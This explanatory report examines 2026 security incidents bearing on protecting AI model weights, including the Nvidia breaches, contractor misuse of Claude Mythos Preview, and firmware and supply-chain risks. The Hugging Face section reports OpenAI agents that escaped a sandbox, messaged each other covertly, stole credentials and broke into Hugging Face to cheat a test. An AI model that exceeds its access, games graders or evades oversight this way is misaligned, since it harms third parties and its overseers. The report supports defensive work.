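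Opinions differ on what the group wanted. Unit 42 thought it was mostly after notoriety and classed the Nvidia case as non-financial extortion, which fits poorly with the group's request for a fee and its offer to sell a tool. KrebsOnSecurity, a security news site, read the group's private chats from March 2022 and found that its teenage leader cared little about ransoms and was obsessed with stealing and leaking source code. The board considered several motives plausible, including money, amusement and ideology, and noted that the group demanded payments but rarely followed up.

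This affects how a victim should respond. A gang that lives off ransoms has to keep its word often enough that later victims will pay, but someone who wants to be famous for leaking source code doesn't have to.

Some attacks failed. The board found that companies did better if they used login apps or physical tokens instead of text messages, and if they quickly noticed odd account activity. It recommended moving to phishing-resistant logins, such as the physical security keys described earlier. It also asked how companies that had lost to a loose group with several juveniles could expect to fare against organised criminals or states.

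A lab can protect weights more tightly than Nvidia could protect its source code, because fewer people need access. Thousands of engineers may need to read and change code every day, but far fewer need to copy the weights of a finished model. Lapsus$ had about as many people as the attackers RAND's SL3 is meant to stop, but probably less money and experience, so a lab at SL3 should be able to stop it.

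The terabyte that Lapsus$ claimed to have taken is more worrying. If the claim is true, the group copied as much data out of Nvidia as a trillion-parameter model takes up.

### The arrests and the trial

Police arrested the most active members of Lapsus$ in March 2022, according to KrebsOnSecurity, but one of them, a British teenager named Arion Kurtaj, later attacked Rockstar, the maker of the *Grand Theft Auto* games. He was on bail at the time over break-ins at Nvidia and the phone company BT/EE. Police had seized his laptop and were housing him for his own protection. He used a hotel television, an Amazon Fire TV Stick and a smartphone, according to Rockstar Files' *The CSRB Lapsus$ Report and Arion Kurtaj's Methods Against Rockstar*, an unofficial site that draws on BBC reports of the trial.

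In August 2023 a jury in London found that Kurtaj had committed the acts he was charged with. Psychiatrists had assessed him as unfit to stand trial, so the jury did not decide whether he had criminal intent. That December a judge ordered him to stay in a secure hospital indefinitely. The jury also convicted a 17-year-old whom the court did not name, and he received an 18-month youth rehabilitation order. The trial is firmer evidence about who attacked Nvidia than the group's Telegram posts.

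### The Gentlemen's deadline

Nvidia was named in several incidents in 2026 but clearly confirmed only one, a breach at a partner. In early May, someone using the name ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen millions of user records from GeForce NOW, Nvidia's game-streaming service. The data was real, but the breach was smaller than the hacker had claimed. HKU's *NVIDIA confirms GeForce NOW data breach affecting Armenian users* (2026) reported that Nvidia found the breach affected only systems run by a partner in Armenia.

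On 18 November The Gentlemen added Nvidia to the website where they name their victims. The entry had Nvidia's logo, its revenue, an address for negotiations and a countdown of about 238 hours, ending on 28 November. It had "DATA INFO – SOON" in place of a description of the stolen data. Matthews (2026), in *Hacking Group Says It Breached Nvidia*, found no sample files or screenshots.

Nvidia replied that it had "found no indication that NVIDIA systems or networks were affected", as quoted in Velasco's *Hackers Give NVIDIA Until November 28 As Ransomware Gang Threatens Data Leak* (2026). It was looking into an incident at an unnamed company that works with it. This reply leaves open the possibility that someone has Nvidia's data, because a supplier can lose a customer's files without any breach of the customer's own network.

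One candidate is Jentech Precision Industrial, a Taiwanese company in Nvidia's server partner programme. The Gentlemen had listed it since 6 October and claimed to have more than nine terabytes of its data, according to HardverFokusz's *Zsarolók célkeresztjébe került az Nvidia* (2026). The site suggested that the group might be using files from Jentech to pressure Nvidia, but nobody has confirmed the connection. The article also mentions unauthorised activity in October on Brev, Nvidia's cloud platform, but does not link it to The Gentlemen.

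The group appeared in mid-2025 and had claimed more than 1,100 victims by November 2026. It rents its ransomware and website to affiliates, who carry out the attacks. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke the Gentlemen* analysed leaked chats in which the group first demanded $250,000 in one negotiation and settled for $190,000.

In another case, the group used data stolen from a British software consultancy to attack a company in Turkey. It then offered the Turkish company proof that the attack had come through the consultancy and encouraged it to consider suing. A breach at a supplier can therefore lead to another at its customer, months after the supplier thinks the matter is over.

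However, Aras Nazarovas, a researcher at the security news site Cybernews, told Matthews that The Gentlemen had exaggerated before, named the wrong victims and presented old data as new. He expected the Nvidia claim to involve either misattributed data or a small breach of little consequence.

The evidence so far supports him. *Nvidia dans le viseur du rançongiciel The Gentlemen* (Baros, 2026) noted that the section for stolen data was still empty four days before the deadline. The deadline then passed without any publicly reported leak of Nvidia files. More than a week later, *Ransomware Group Claims It Stole 650 GB of Nvidia Data* (Faisal, 2026) still described the claim as unconfirmed. Journalists and tracking services watch these sites closely, so a real release would probably have been reported.

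The silence doesn't prove that the group had nothing. Extortion groups sometimes hold data back while they negotiate or look for a buyer, and they usually remove a victim's listing if the victim pays. There is no public evidence that Nvidia negotiated or paid.

### INC Ransom's 650 gigabytes

INC Ransom listed Nvidia on 3 December 2026, and *NVIDIA Hit with a massive 650GB data theft claim by INC Ransom* (Naprys, 2026) reported the listing that day. The group claimed to have stolen about 650 GB of files on projects from 2019 to 2026 and gave Nvidia 21 days, until about 24 December. It said the theft was unrelated to earlier incidents.

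The group's inventory includes design files, parts lists, test results, drivers, and firmware and debugging data for several server components, according to Antipov's *NVIDIA дали 3 недели на размышления* (2026). The group also claimed to have plans for new data centres and a technology roadmap covering Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest platform for AI data centres. It mentioned joint projects with Oracle and Meta, but Le Monde Informatique's *NVIDIA : INC Ransom revendique le vol de 650 Go de données* (2026) rightly warned that this does not mean anyone broke into those two companies.

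Unlike The Gentlemen, INC Ransom gave outsiders something to examine. It published 25 screenshots of presentations, tables and diagrams, some marked as confidential Nvidia material. Rasa Jurgutytė of Cybernews saw parts lists and what were probably layouts of data-centre equipment. The group also gained some credibility that same week, when the consulting firm Accenture confirmed a limited breach after the group made a similar accusation. The screenshots are still weak evidence of a theft on this scale, because all 25 could come from a handful of documents.

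The origin of the files is also unclear. Some of the documents name Ingrasys, a server maker known to supply Nvidia. One would expect Nvidia to have parts lists, server firmware, requests for quotes and plans for large customers, but a company that assembles servers would need many of them too. The screenshots could therefore be real even if nobody broke into Nvidia.

Nvidia had not specifically addressed INC Ransom's claim by 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *INC Ransom Claims 650 GB of Files Came From Nvidia* (2026). Some articles repeat Nvidia's November statement that its own systems appeared unaffected, but that statement was about The Gentlemen's claim. As of early December, INC Ransom's claim is better supported than The Gentlemen's, but neither has been confirmed as a breach of Nvidia.

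INC Ransom published more than ten phone numbers that it said belonged to Nvidia executives and employees. These may be the most immediate danger from the haul. Criminals can use them for phishing, and NSO's customers needed only a phone number to attack an iPhone with FORCEDENTRY.

### From a chip maker to a lab's weights

Even if a lab encrypts its weights in storage, an ordinary AI server holds them unencrypted in the memory of its graphics chips while the model runs. Someone who controls the software beneath the operating system may be able to access them there, and security programs running on the operating system might not detect it.

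INC Ransom's inventory lists three parts of that lower layer. The BIOS is the firmware that starts the machine and loads the operating system. The BMC, or baseboard management controller, is a small separate computer on the server's main board that lets administrators restart or reinstall the server remotely, even when the main processor is off. The CPLD is a programmable chip that typically handles basic jobs such as switching on components in the right order. Malicious firmware in one of these can survive when a lab wipes the disks and reinstalls the software.

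Well-designed hardware checks the signatures on its firmware, much as Windows does with drivers. It stores a public key, or a fingerprint of one, and does not start firmware unless it was signed with the matching private key. The type of data stolen therefore matters more than the amount.

| Stolen item | Has it been part of a theft or claim? | Could the thief pass as the chip maker? | Main use to someone who wants weights |
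|---|---|---|---|
| Private key for signing server firmware | No public sign of it | Yes | Making a server accept altered firmware |
| Private key for signing Windows drivers | Lapsus$ leaked two | Yes, on Windows | Attacking staff computers; most AI servers run Linux |
| Source code and firmware files | Lapsus$ and INC Ransom claimed both or part of this | No | Looking for flaws |
| Chip designs | Lapsus$ claimed them | No | Looking for flaws that software updates may not fix |
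| Debugging data | INC Ransom claimed it | Only if it contains keys or passwords | Learning how to study the hardware, or unlocking test functions |
| Staff logins | Lapsus$ leaked them | Only if they lead to the signing system | Getting into the chip maker |
| Parts lists and data-centre plans | INC Ransom claimed them | No | Planning physical access or supplying counterfeit parts |

A stolen private key for signing firmware would be the worst loss, because an attacker could use it to make altered firmware look genuine to every server that trusts the key. Replacing the key may also be difficult, since some chips have the means of checking it permanently built in, and the maker can switch them to another key only if it planned for this in advance. Confidential computing has a similar weakness, because it relies on secret keys in the hardware to prove which software is running.

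Even then, the thief would have to get the altered firmware onto the lab's servers, through a hacked administrator's account, a poisoned update or someone who handles the machines before delivery. The firmware would then have to find the weights and send them out without anyone stopping the transfer, or send out the key to an encrypted copy that the thief can reach more easily.

Stealing designs and source code does not break the signature check. It saves an attacker time, because reading a program's source code is easier than working out what the compiled program does. The attacker may find a flaw that lets unsigned code run, but that flaw existed before the theft, and the maker can look for it too. Good security engineering assumes that attackers will eventually see the design. In May 2022, two months after the Lapsus$ deadline, Nvidia published the source code of part of its Linux driver.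 It kept much of the rest closed, and there is no evidence that it was responding to the demand.

Stolen staff logins could be more dangerous than stolen designs if they give access to the systems where a chip maker builds and signs its software. An attacker with that access could add malicious code before the software is signed, and every customer would receive it as a normal update. The SolarWinds attackers reached Microsoft and the Pentagon this way, through what is called a supply-chain attack. ThreatDown wrote that Nvidia's main worry in the first days of the 2022 breach was that someone had added something to one of its software updates. There is no public evidence that Lapsus$ did this, and it would have been out of character for a group so eager to announce its attacks, though a state would have kept quiet.

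Chip makers can reduce the risk by keeping private keys in hardware that signs files without releasing the key. An intruder might still get a file signed while inside the network, but could not steal the key. Labs can also record the fingerprint of each firmware version they have tested and reject everything else, even if it carries a valid signature. This would catch firmware that a thief had altered and signed with a stolen key, provided that the check doesn't depend on the component it is checking. A malicious update that the lab had tested and approved would still get through.

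## Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. A handful of outsiders started using it the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which first reported the access two weeks later. One of them reportedly had a genuine login from contract work for Anthropic. There is no sign that any of them obtained the model's weights.

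Labs give many outsiders, including contractors, suppliers and partners, some access to their systems. In this case the group reportedly also used data stolen from another company, Mercor, to work out where to find the model. Hackers had taken that data in an unrelated attack that reached Mercor through a poisoned software package.

### A model for defenders only

Mythos Preview's hacking skills came from training in coding, reasoning and acting independently, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for security work. The company used it to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox.

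The same skills would help an attacker, so Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. Members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and more than 40 other organisations, and Anthropic offered them $100 million in credits to use the model. CISA, the US government's cyber-defence agency, had no access (Tech Brew, *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*, 2026).

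### From a security scanner to Mercor

The events began in March 2026 with Trivy, an open-source program that checks software for known flaws. A criminal group called TeamPCP compromised it through a badly configured automated job on GitHub, according to BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise*. LiteLLM, an open-source package that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface, ran Trivy in its own automated checks. This gave the attackers the token that LiteLLM's developers used to publish new versions on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. The attackers used it to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

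Anyone who installed one of these versions also installed malware that looked for cloud logins, server keys, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys programs use to access AI models. This was a supply-chain attack like the one on SolarWinds, except that the attackers compromised one supplier to reach another. The versions came from LiteLLM's real account, so a user who checked the publisher would have found nothing wrong.

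SecurityWeek's *Mercor Hit by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* dates the LiteLLM attack to 27 March, a week after the one on Trivy. Mercor, which recruits people to help train AI models and works with several leading developers, then said the attack had affected it. It hired outside investigators and said it had moved quickly to contain the incident.

Lapsus$, the name behind the 2022 attack on Nvidia, claimed the theft. It listed 939 GB of source code, 211 GB of database records and 3 TB of stored files, a little over 4 TB in total. The Record had earlier reported a claim of only hundreds of gigabytes, and Mercor did not immediately answer its questions about Lapsus$. The group published samples that Fortune (2026) described as apparent Slack messages, support tickets and two videos of Mercor's AI systems talking to contractors. These suggest that Lapsus$ had some of Mercor's data but don't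 establish how much, and VPNCentral's *Mercor confirms cyberattack tied to LiteLLM compromise* rightly warns against treating the 4 TB as confirmed.

It is also unclear how Lapsus$ came to benefit from TeamPCP's attack. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says Lapsus$ used the LiteLLM compromise to get into Mercor, but doesn't explain whether the two groups worked together. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor, and people whose personal information had leaked filed class actions.

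### Guessing where the model was

The outsiders belonged to a private channel on Discord, a chat service, whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. They run bots that search sites such as GitHub for details that labs have left exposed. According to the original report, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the outsiders made "an educated guess about the model's online location". The Mercor breach had revealed the format Anthropic had used for other models, and they based their guess on that format.

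Guessing the model's name correctly should not have been enough to gain access. A program that uses an AI model over the internet normally sends the provider a key and the model's name. The provider's server should check that the key is genuine and that its owner may use that model. If the server skips the second check, or grants permission too broadly, anyone with a genuine key can reach an unannounced model by guessing its name. In eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, Shane Fry of RunSafe Security said that the Mythos users had got in "reportedly by just changing a model name". Anthropic has not said which checks were in place.

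The genuine key apparently came from a member of the group who had evaluated Anthropic's models for another company and had permission to use them. Bloomberg did not name that company, which may or may not have been Mercor. This person was an insider in the sense used earlier, but worked for a contractor rather than the lab.

Tom's Hardware overstated the connection when it wrote that "Anthropic was breached because of a breach at Mercor". The Mercor data helped the group guess a name, but the name would have been useless without the contractor's permission. People who spend their time looking for unreleased models might have worked out the naming format anyway. The size of the Mercor theft matters little because a naming format is very short.

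Most of this account comes from one anonymous person. The wording of the extract implies that this was the contractor, who would know how the group got in but also had reason to make it sound harmless. The person's screenshots and live demonstration of the model are good evidence that the group could use Mythos, but much weaker evidence of how it gained access.

| Part of the story | Who vouches for it | How sure it is |
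|---|---|---|
| Attackers got into LiteLLM | LiteLLM | Confirmed |
| They got in through Trivy | LiteLLM, which says it believes so | Probable |
| The LiteLLM attack affected Mercor | Mercor | Confirmed |
| Lapsus$ took about 4 TB from Mercor | Lapsus$ | Samples published, total unverified |
| Mercor's data revealed Anthropic's naming format | Bloomberg's source | Unconfirmed |
| The group used a contractor's permission | Bloomberg's source | Unconfirmed, but fits Anthropic's statement |
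| The group could use Mythos | Bloomberg's source, with a live demonstration | Very likely |
| The group avoided hacking tasks | Bloomberg's source | Unconfirmed |
| The group did not reach Anthropic's own systems | Anthropic, which says it found no evidence that it did | Plausible, no details published |

Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" to the model "through one of our third-party vendor environments". EM360Tech describes that environment as a computer system that Anthropic reserves for its outside vendors. Anthropic told PYMNTS that it had found no evidence of activity beyond those vendors (*Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*). It did not confirm the intrusion or any connection with Mercor.

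### Two weeks of building simple websites

According to the source, the group used Mythos regularly but gave it no hacking tasks. Members asked it for things like simple websites, partly because they hoped Anthropic wouldn't notice. The source also said the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models. If that is true, the problem was probably how the vendor system granted permissions in general, rather than a mistake with one new model.

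No public source suggests that Anthropic found the group before a journalist did. Its statement was a response to a report. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) said on 23 April that the group reportedly still had access. The only indication of when access ended is in Inblix (2026), a summary of an article in The Verge. The summary says the group had access for two weeks before it was cut off. Counting from 7 April, that would be 21 April, the day the story came out.

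Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of its investigation or said what it changed. It announced security improvements that August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but these followed other incidents, in which its models broke into outside systems during tests.

Anthropic did better in October, when researchers at the firm Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into its internal systems in under 12 hours. They reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including pay details and Slack messages. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic said that its monitoring had picked up some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it closed the access the same day, and that the researchers had not reached source code or weights. This intrusion was perhaps easier to notice than the unauthorised use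 in April, since a contractor who builds websites with an AI model looks much like any other user.

### What Anthropic could still control

The Discord group could send questions to Mythos and read the answers, but the weights stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled. Anthropic could therefore end the access by cancelling a login, and could use any records it kept of the group's requests to check whether the story about simple websites was true. If the group had stolen a copy of the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off its access or checked its requests.

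A lab can withdraw a model quickly, as Anthropic did that June. The US government barred it from providing Fable 5, a public model, and Mythos 5, the model underneath it, to foreign nationals anywhere. Officials were worried because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull the model, according to a source familiar with the company cited in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). It switched both models off for everyone. The order would not have stopped someone who had already copied the weights from using them.

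Logs are also useful long after the event. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing similar or worse. But an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set that contained one of the four, so keeping logs doesn't guarantee that a search will cover the right ones.

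Cutting off access would not undo any distillation, though a few hobbyists making websites would not have collected many answers in two weeks. A more particular risk with a model like Mythos is that a hacker could use it to find zero-days and keep them after losing access. Anthropic would need to check the logs to rule this out, and it has not said whether it did.

Some commentators assumed that spies had got in too. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic’s Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026) asked why anyone should suppose that Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies had not. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum had access, "it's already been breached by China". This is a fair point about how hard the access was to get, since a state could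 easily recruit a contractor, but it isn't evidence that one did.

In June the news site Semafor reported that US officials suspected a China-linked group, but accounts of the story differ on what the group was suspected of. According to O'Brien (2026), in *China may have accessed Mythos*, officials suspected that the group had access to Mythos. According to Nolan, they suspected that it had used the method Amazon found for getting round the safeguards, which a person could try with an ordinary account. Semafor did not know what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with it. Nothing public connects this suspicion to the Discord group.

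### The source code that Anthropic published by accident

A week before the Mythos launch, Anthropic exposed some of its own code without being attacked. On 31 March 2026 the security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed that the newest version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, included a file that should not have been there. The file let anyone read nearly 2,000 source files and more than 512,000 lines of code, according to The Hacker News (2026).

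The file was a source map. Before a company releases a program like Claude Code, it usually uses a tool to convert the code into a compact form that people can hardly read. A source map records how the compact version corresponds to the original, so that the company's programmers can trace errors. Anyone who has the map can also use it to recover the original. Anthropic had uploaded the file to npm, a public library of JavaScript software, as part of Claude Code version 2.1.88.

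Shou posted the discovery on X, and within hours people had saved the whole codebase in several places on GitHub, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). Anthropic removed the package, but by then people had copied the code more than 40,000 times, *Inside Claude Code* reports. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release, denied that anyone had breached its security, and said the leak included no sensitive customer data or credentials. The leak also did not include model weights, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic’s Claude Code source code was exposed through an npm packaging mistake*.

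The code leak was worse than the Mythos case in one respect, because Anthropic could close the Discord group's access but could not recall 40,000 copies of its code. The code was probably less valuable than the use of Mythos, though, and much of what it revealed will go out of date as Anthropic changes the product. Weights are too large to slip into a software package unnoticed, but someone could still expose them by setting the wrong permissions on a storage server, which is how Microsoft left 38 terabytes of data open in 2023.

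It was also the second such mistake in a few days. Anthropic had left close to 3,000 files publicly available, including a draft blog post about Mythos, which is how Fortune (2026) learned that the model existed. There is no evidence that the Discord group used either leak to get into Mythos. But the group's bots were searching for this kind of mistake, and by the time Anthropic announced the model, its name had already been in the news.

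### How many outsiders have access

Lindner thought a leak of Mythos was almost inevitable, because the companies in Project Glasswing had probably given thousands of people access in total. Even a small risk per person makes a leak likely among that many people. If each person independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing access with someone who shouldn't have it, the chance that at least one of 1,000 people would do so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Among 3,000 people, it is about 95%.

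The reported leak did not come from those companies, however. It came from someone evaluating models for a contractor, and Anthropic has not published how many such people there are. A count of the official testers therefore misses some of the people who could reach the model:

| Outside party | Known number | What it can affect | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations testing Mythos | The named partners and more than 40 others in April; roughly 150 more in June | Use of the model | No confirmed leak |
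| Contractors evaluating models | Not published | Use of released and unreleased models | One reportedly let a Discord group use Mythos |
| Data companies such as Mercor | Not published | Information about how labs train and name models | Hackers got into Mercor |
| Developers of software packages | Not published | Any computer that installs their updates | Attackers put malware in LiteLLM |
| Builders of test environments | One, in the four incidents Anthropic described | What a model can reach during a test | A mistake connected models to the internet |

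The June figure comes from LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*, and it is consistent with the total of about 200 firms in IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Anthropic thus roughly quadrupled the number of organisations with access about two months after the leak. The expansion may well have been right, because every extra defender can find and fix flaws. But it makes limiting the harm from any single careless or dishonest tester more important.

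The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* blames Anthropic for relying on vendor environments instead of technical controls. The most obvious control is to give each login a list of the models it may use and refuse everything else. A lab could also raise an alarm when someone requests an unreleased model that is not on their list. If the group did get in by guessing a name, that alarm could have caught it on the first day, however innocent the group's questions were. Neither measure would stop an authorised tester from sharing a login. To prevent that, a lab can tie the login to a particular computer and a physical security key.

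Labs need different defences against poisoned software. A lab can wait a few days before installing a new version of a package, because other users often discover malware in that time, though this also delays genuine security fixes unless the lab makes exceptions for them. It can also keep long-lived keys off the machines where it installs outside code, so that malware like that planted in LiteLLM has little to steal. A lab has less control over its suppliers, so Mercor could still have lost the same data even if Anthropic had done all of this perfectly.

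IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) stresses that the group used ordinary, well-known techniques. This reflects badly on how Anthropic managed access, but it doesn't mean the weights were equally exposed. People who test a model or write training data for it need only its answers, so a lab can keep the weights away from nearly all of them. Cloud companies are the main exception, because labs run their models on servers rented from them.

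## OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026 the intruders were AI agents run by OpenAI, rather than people as in the earlier cases. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through a task on its own. During an internal test of hacking ability, the agents got out of an environment meant to be cut off from the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets that developers share. Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

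### Looking for the answers to a test

In the test, called ExploitGym, a model gets vulnerable software and has to produce a working attack on it. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such requests to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI (2026) first said the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which it was already selling in a more restricted form, and a more capable unreleased model. The unreleased model, a research prototype trained to be very persistent, did most of the hacking.

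OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were trying to cheat. The 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks left messages for one another in an internal service for installing software. They also found zero-days in that service and used it to reach the internet, where they guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that communicated without permission between 7 and 13 July.

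The cheating did not help. Most of the agents already had the answer that OpenAI's grader required, but they kept going because they had read online that a grader might also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

### What each company knew, and when

Hugging Face uses language models to sort through its security alerts, and a combination of signals exposed the intrusion early in the week of 13 July. By then the agents had spent a weekend moving through its internal systems. One fix listed in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is that a serious alert now reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend alerts had been slower.

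OpenAI had earlier warnings and more of them. The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using the message system, and agents reaching the internet without permission | |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to the hacking test and let the test continue | |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over the software service, and shut it down | |
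| 7 July | The hacking tests resume | |
| 11–13 July | The agents' activity continues | Agents break in and spread |
| 16 July | | Announces an attack by AI agents of unknown origin |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data is affected | |
| 19 July | A new alert leads staff to stop the tests | |
| 20 July | Connects its agents to the break-in | Learns the cause |
| 21 July | Tells the public | |

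OpenAI probably had its best chance to prevent the break-in on 5 July. Its security staff rebuilt the service and blocked the flaw they had found, but by 8 July agents were back on the internet through a different flaw. The leaders handling the incident didn't understand how significant the agents' messages were, although another team had seen some of them in May. OpenAI has since admitted that it should have acted sooner on some of the early signs.

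OpenAI discovered its own role almost by accident. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had stolen them. It had also contacted the FBI by then, according to The Decoder. OpenAI described the discovery in a later conference talk, and the programmer Simon Willison highlighted that part.

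Even the last alert did not prevent damage inside OpenAI. It went off at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert. A response within five and a half hours might be respectable against a human intruder, but these agents could do a great deal in that time.

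### What the agents reached at Hugging Face

The agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and took full control of at least one. They copied four private code repositories and some private data, mostly related to the tests. They also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, databases, private network and staff messaging.

Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models, datasets or apps on its site, and verified that its published software was clean. This was the most important finding for people outside the company, because many developers download models from the site and a malicious change could have become a supply-chain attack. The agents did alter one private code repository and draft a change to the company's software, but that change was never used.

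Ordinary mistakes helped the agents as much as new flaws did. The agents found 14 working Hugging Face logins that users had left in a public dataset. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes a shared credential at Hugging Face that carried full administrator rights. OpenAI had given many separate test runs the same login to its software service.

### An investigation on Hugging Face's own machines

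Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to help analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. In hours instead of the usual days, Hugging Face reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the agents had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Running the model locally also meant that the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. Hugging Face now advises others to choose and test such a model before they need one.

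In an earlier post, Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that uneven access to models is making software harder to secure. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders, but a smaller victim might not be approved during an attack.

### What the companies changed

Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used to run code, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what may run on its servers.

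OpenAI blocked the test, shut down the research model and cut back the internet access of its research systems. It now requires automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning when a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In late August, the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, was still on hold.

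OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company improved the monitoring after studying this incident, so this was an easy test. OpenAI also found that the models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. That is reassuring for customers, but a lab has to test its models without those protections, on its own network.

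### Were any weights at risk?

Neither company has reported that the agents took model weights or tried to. OpenAI said the incident had no impact on customer data or its products, but that assurance does not mention weights.

The agents gained full administrator access to a cluster of computers that supported the isolated test machines. A test machine carries out a model's commands, but the model itself normally runs on other servers, so control of the cluster would not automatically have exposed the weights. The 956 secrets are more worrying because OpenAI has not listed everything they could give access to. By 23 July, OpenAI had locked down the weights of the research model and related models. It later moved them to restricted storage, removed the other copies and began changing the encryption keys. These steps aren't a sign of theft, because a lab might take them just to stop anyone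 running a dangerous model again.

The agents also had an unapproved route to the internet from 8 July, and OpenAI did not start shutting it down until after the alert on 19 July. Sending one terabyte in 11 days takes a steady 8.4 megabits per second, which is slower than many home connections. An egress limit that only catches sudden, large transfers could miss one that slow. However, nobody has shown that the route could have carried a whole model, and the largest download whose size OpenAI gives was only 731 megabytes.

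RAND's 2024 attacker classes were all made up of people. A capable model inside a lab's network is another possible attacker, with some advantages over a human insider. The lab gives it computing power and tools, it can work day and night, and many copies can share what they find. It could endanger the weights even if stealing them isn't its goal, since the agents in July stole credentials and took over servers only to pass a test. Someone who gained control of such a model, or fed it false instructions, could use the same skills to steal the weights.

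OpenAI had validated its isolated environment before the incident, but the agents still got out by using zero-days. A lab therefore needs to test its isolation against a model as capable as the one inside, and to repeat the test for each stronger model.

Other organisations have had similar incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for danger, reports in *Updates on AISI's work* that Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an unauthorised supply-chain attack during one of the institute's hacking tests.

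### A company network for $168

On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it has built. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that experts had reviewed the network's security design and that it had no deliberately planted way in. Its fictional owner does sensitive commercial research, which makes it a fair stand-in for an AI lab. Experts spent five months building the network, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and expected it to withstand attacks for some time.

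OpenAI's newest models beat it at the first attempt. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, gives the counts:

| Model | Runs in which it compromised the network |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Both amounts are within the budget RAND assigns to an amateur. As recently as April, Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the institute's older and easier network, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

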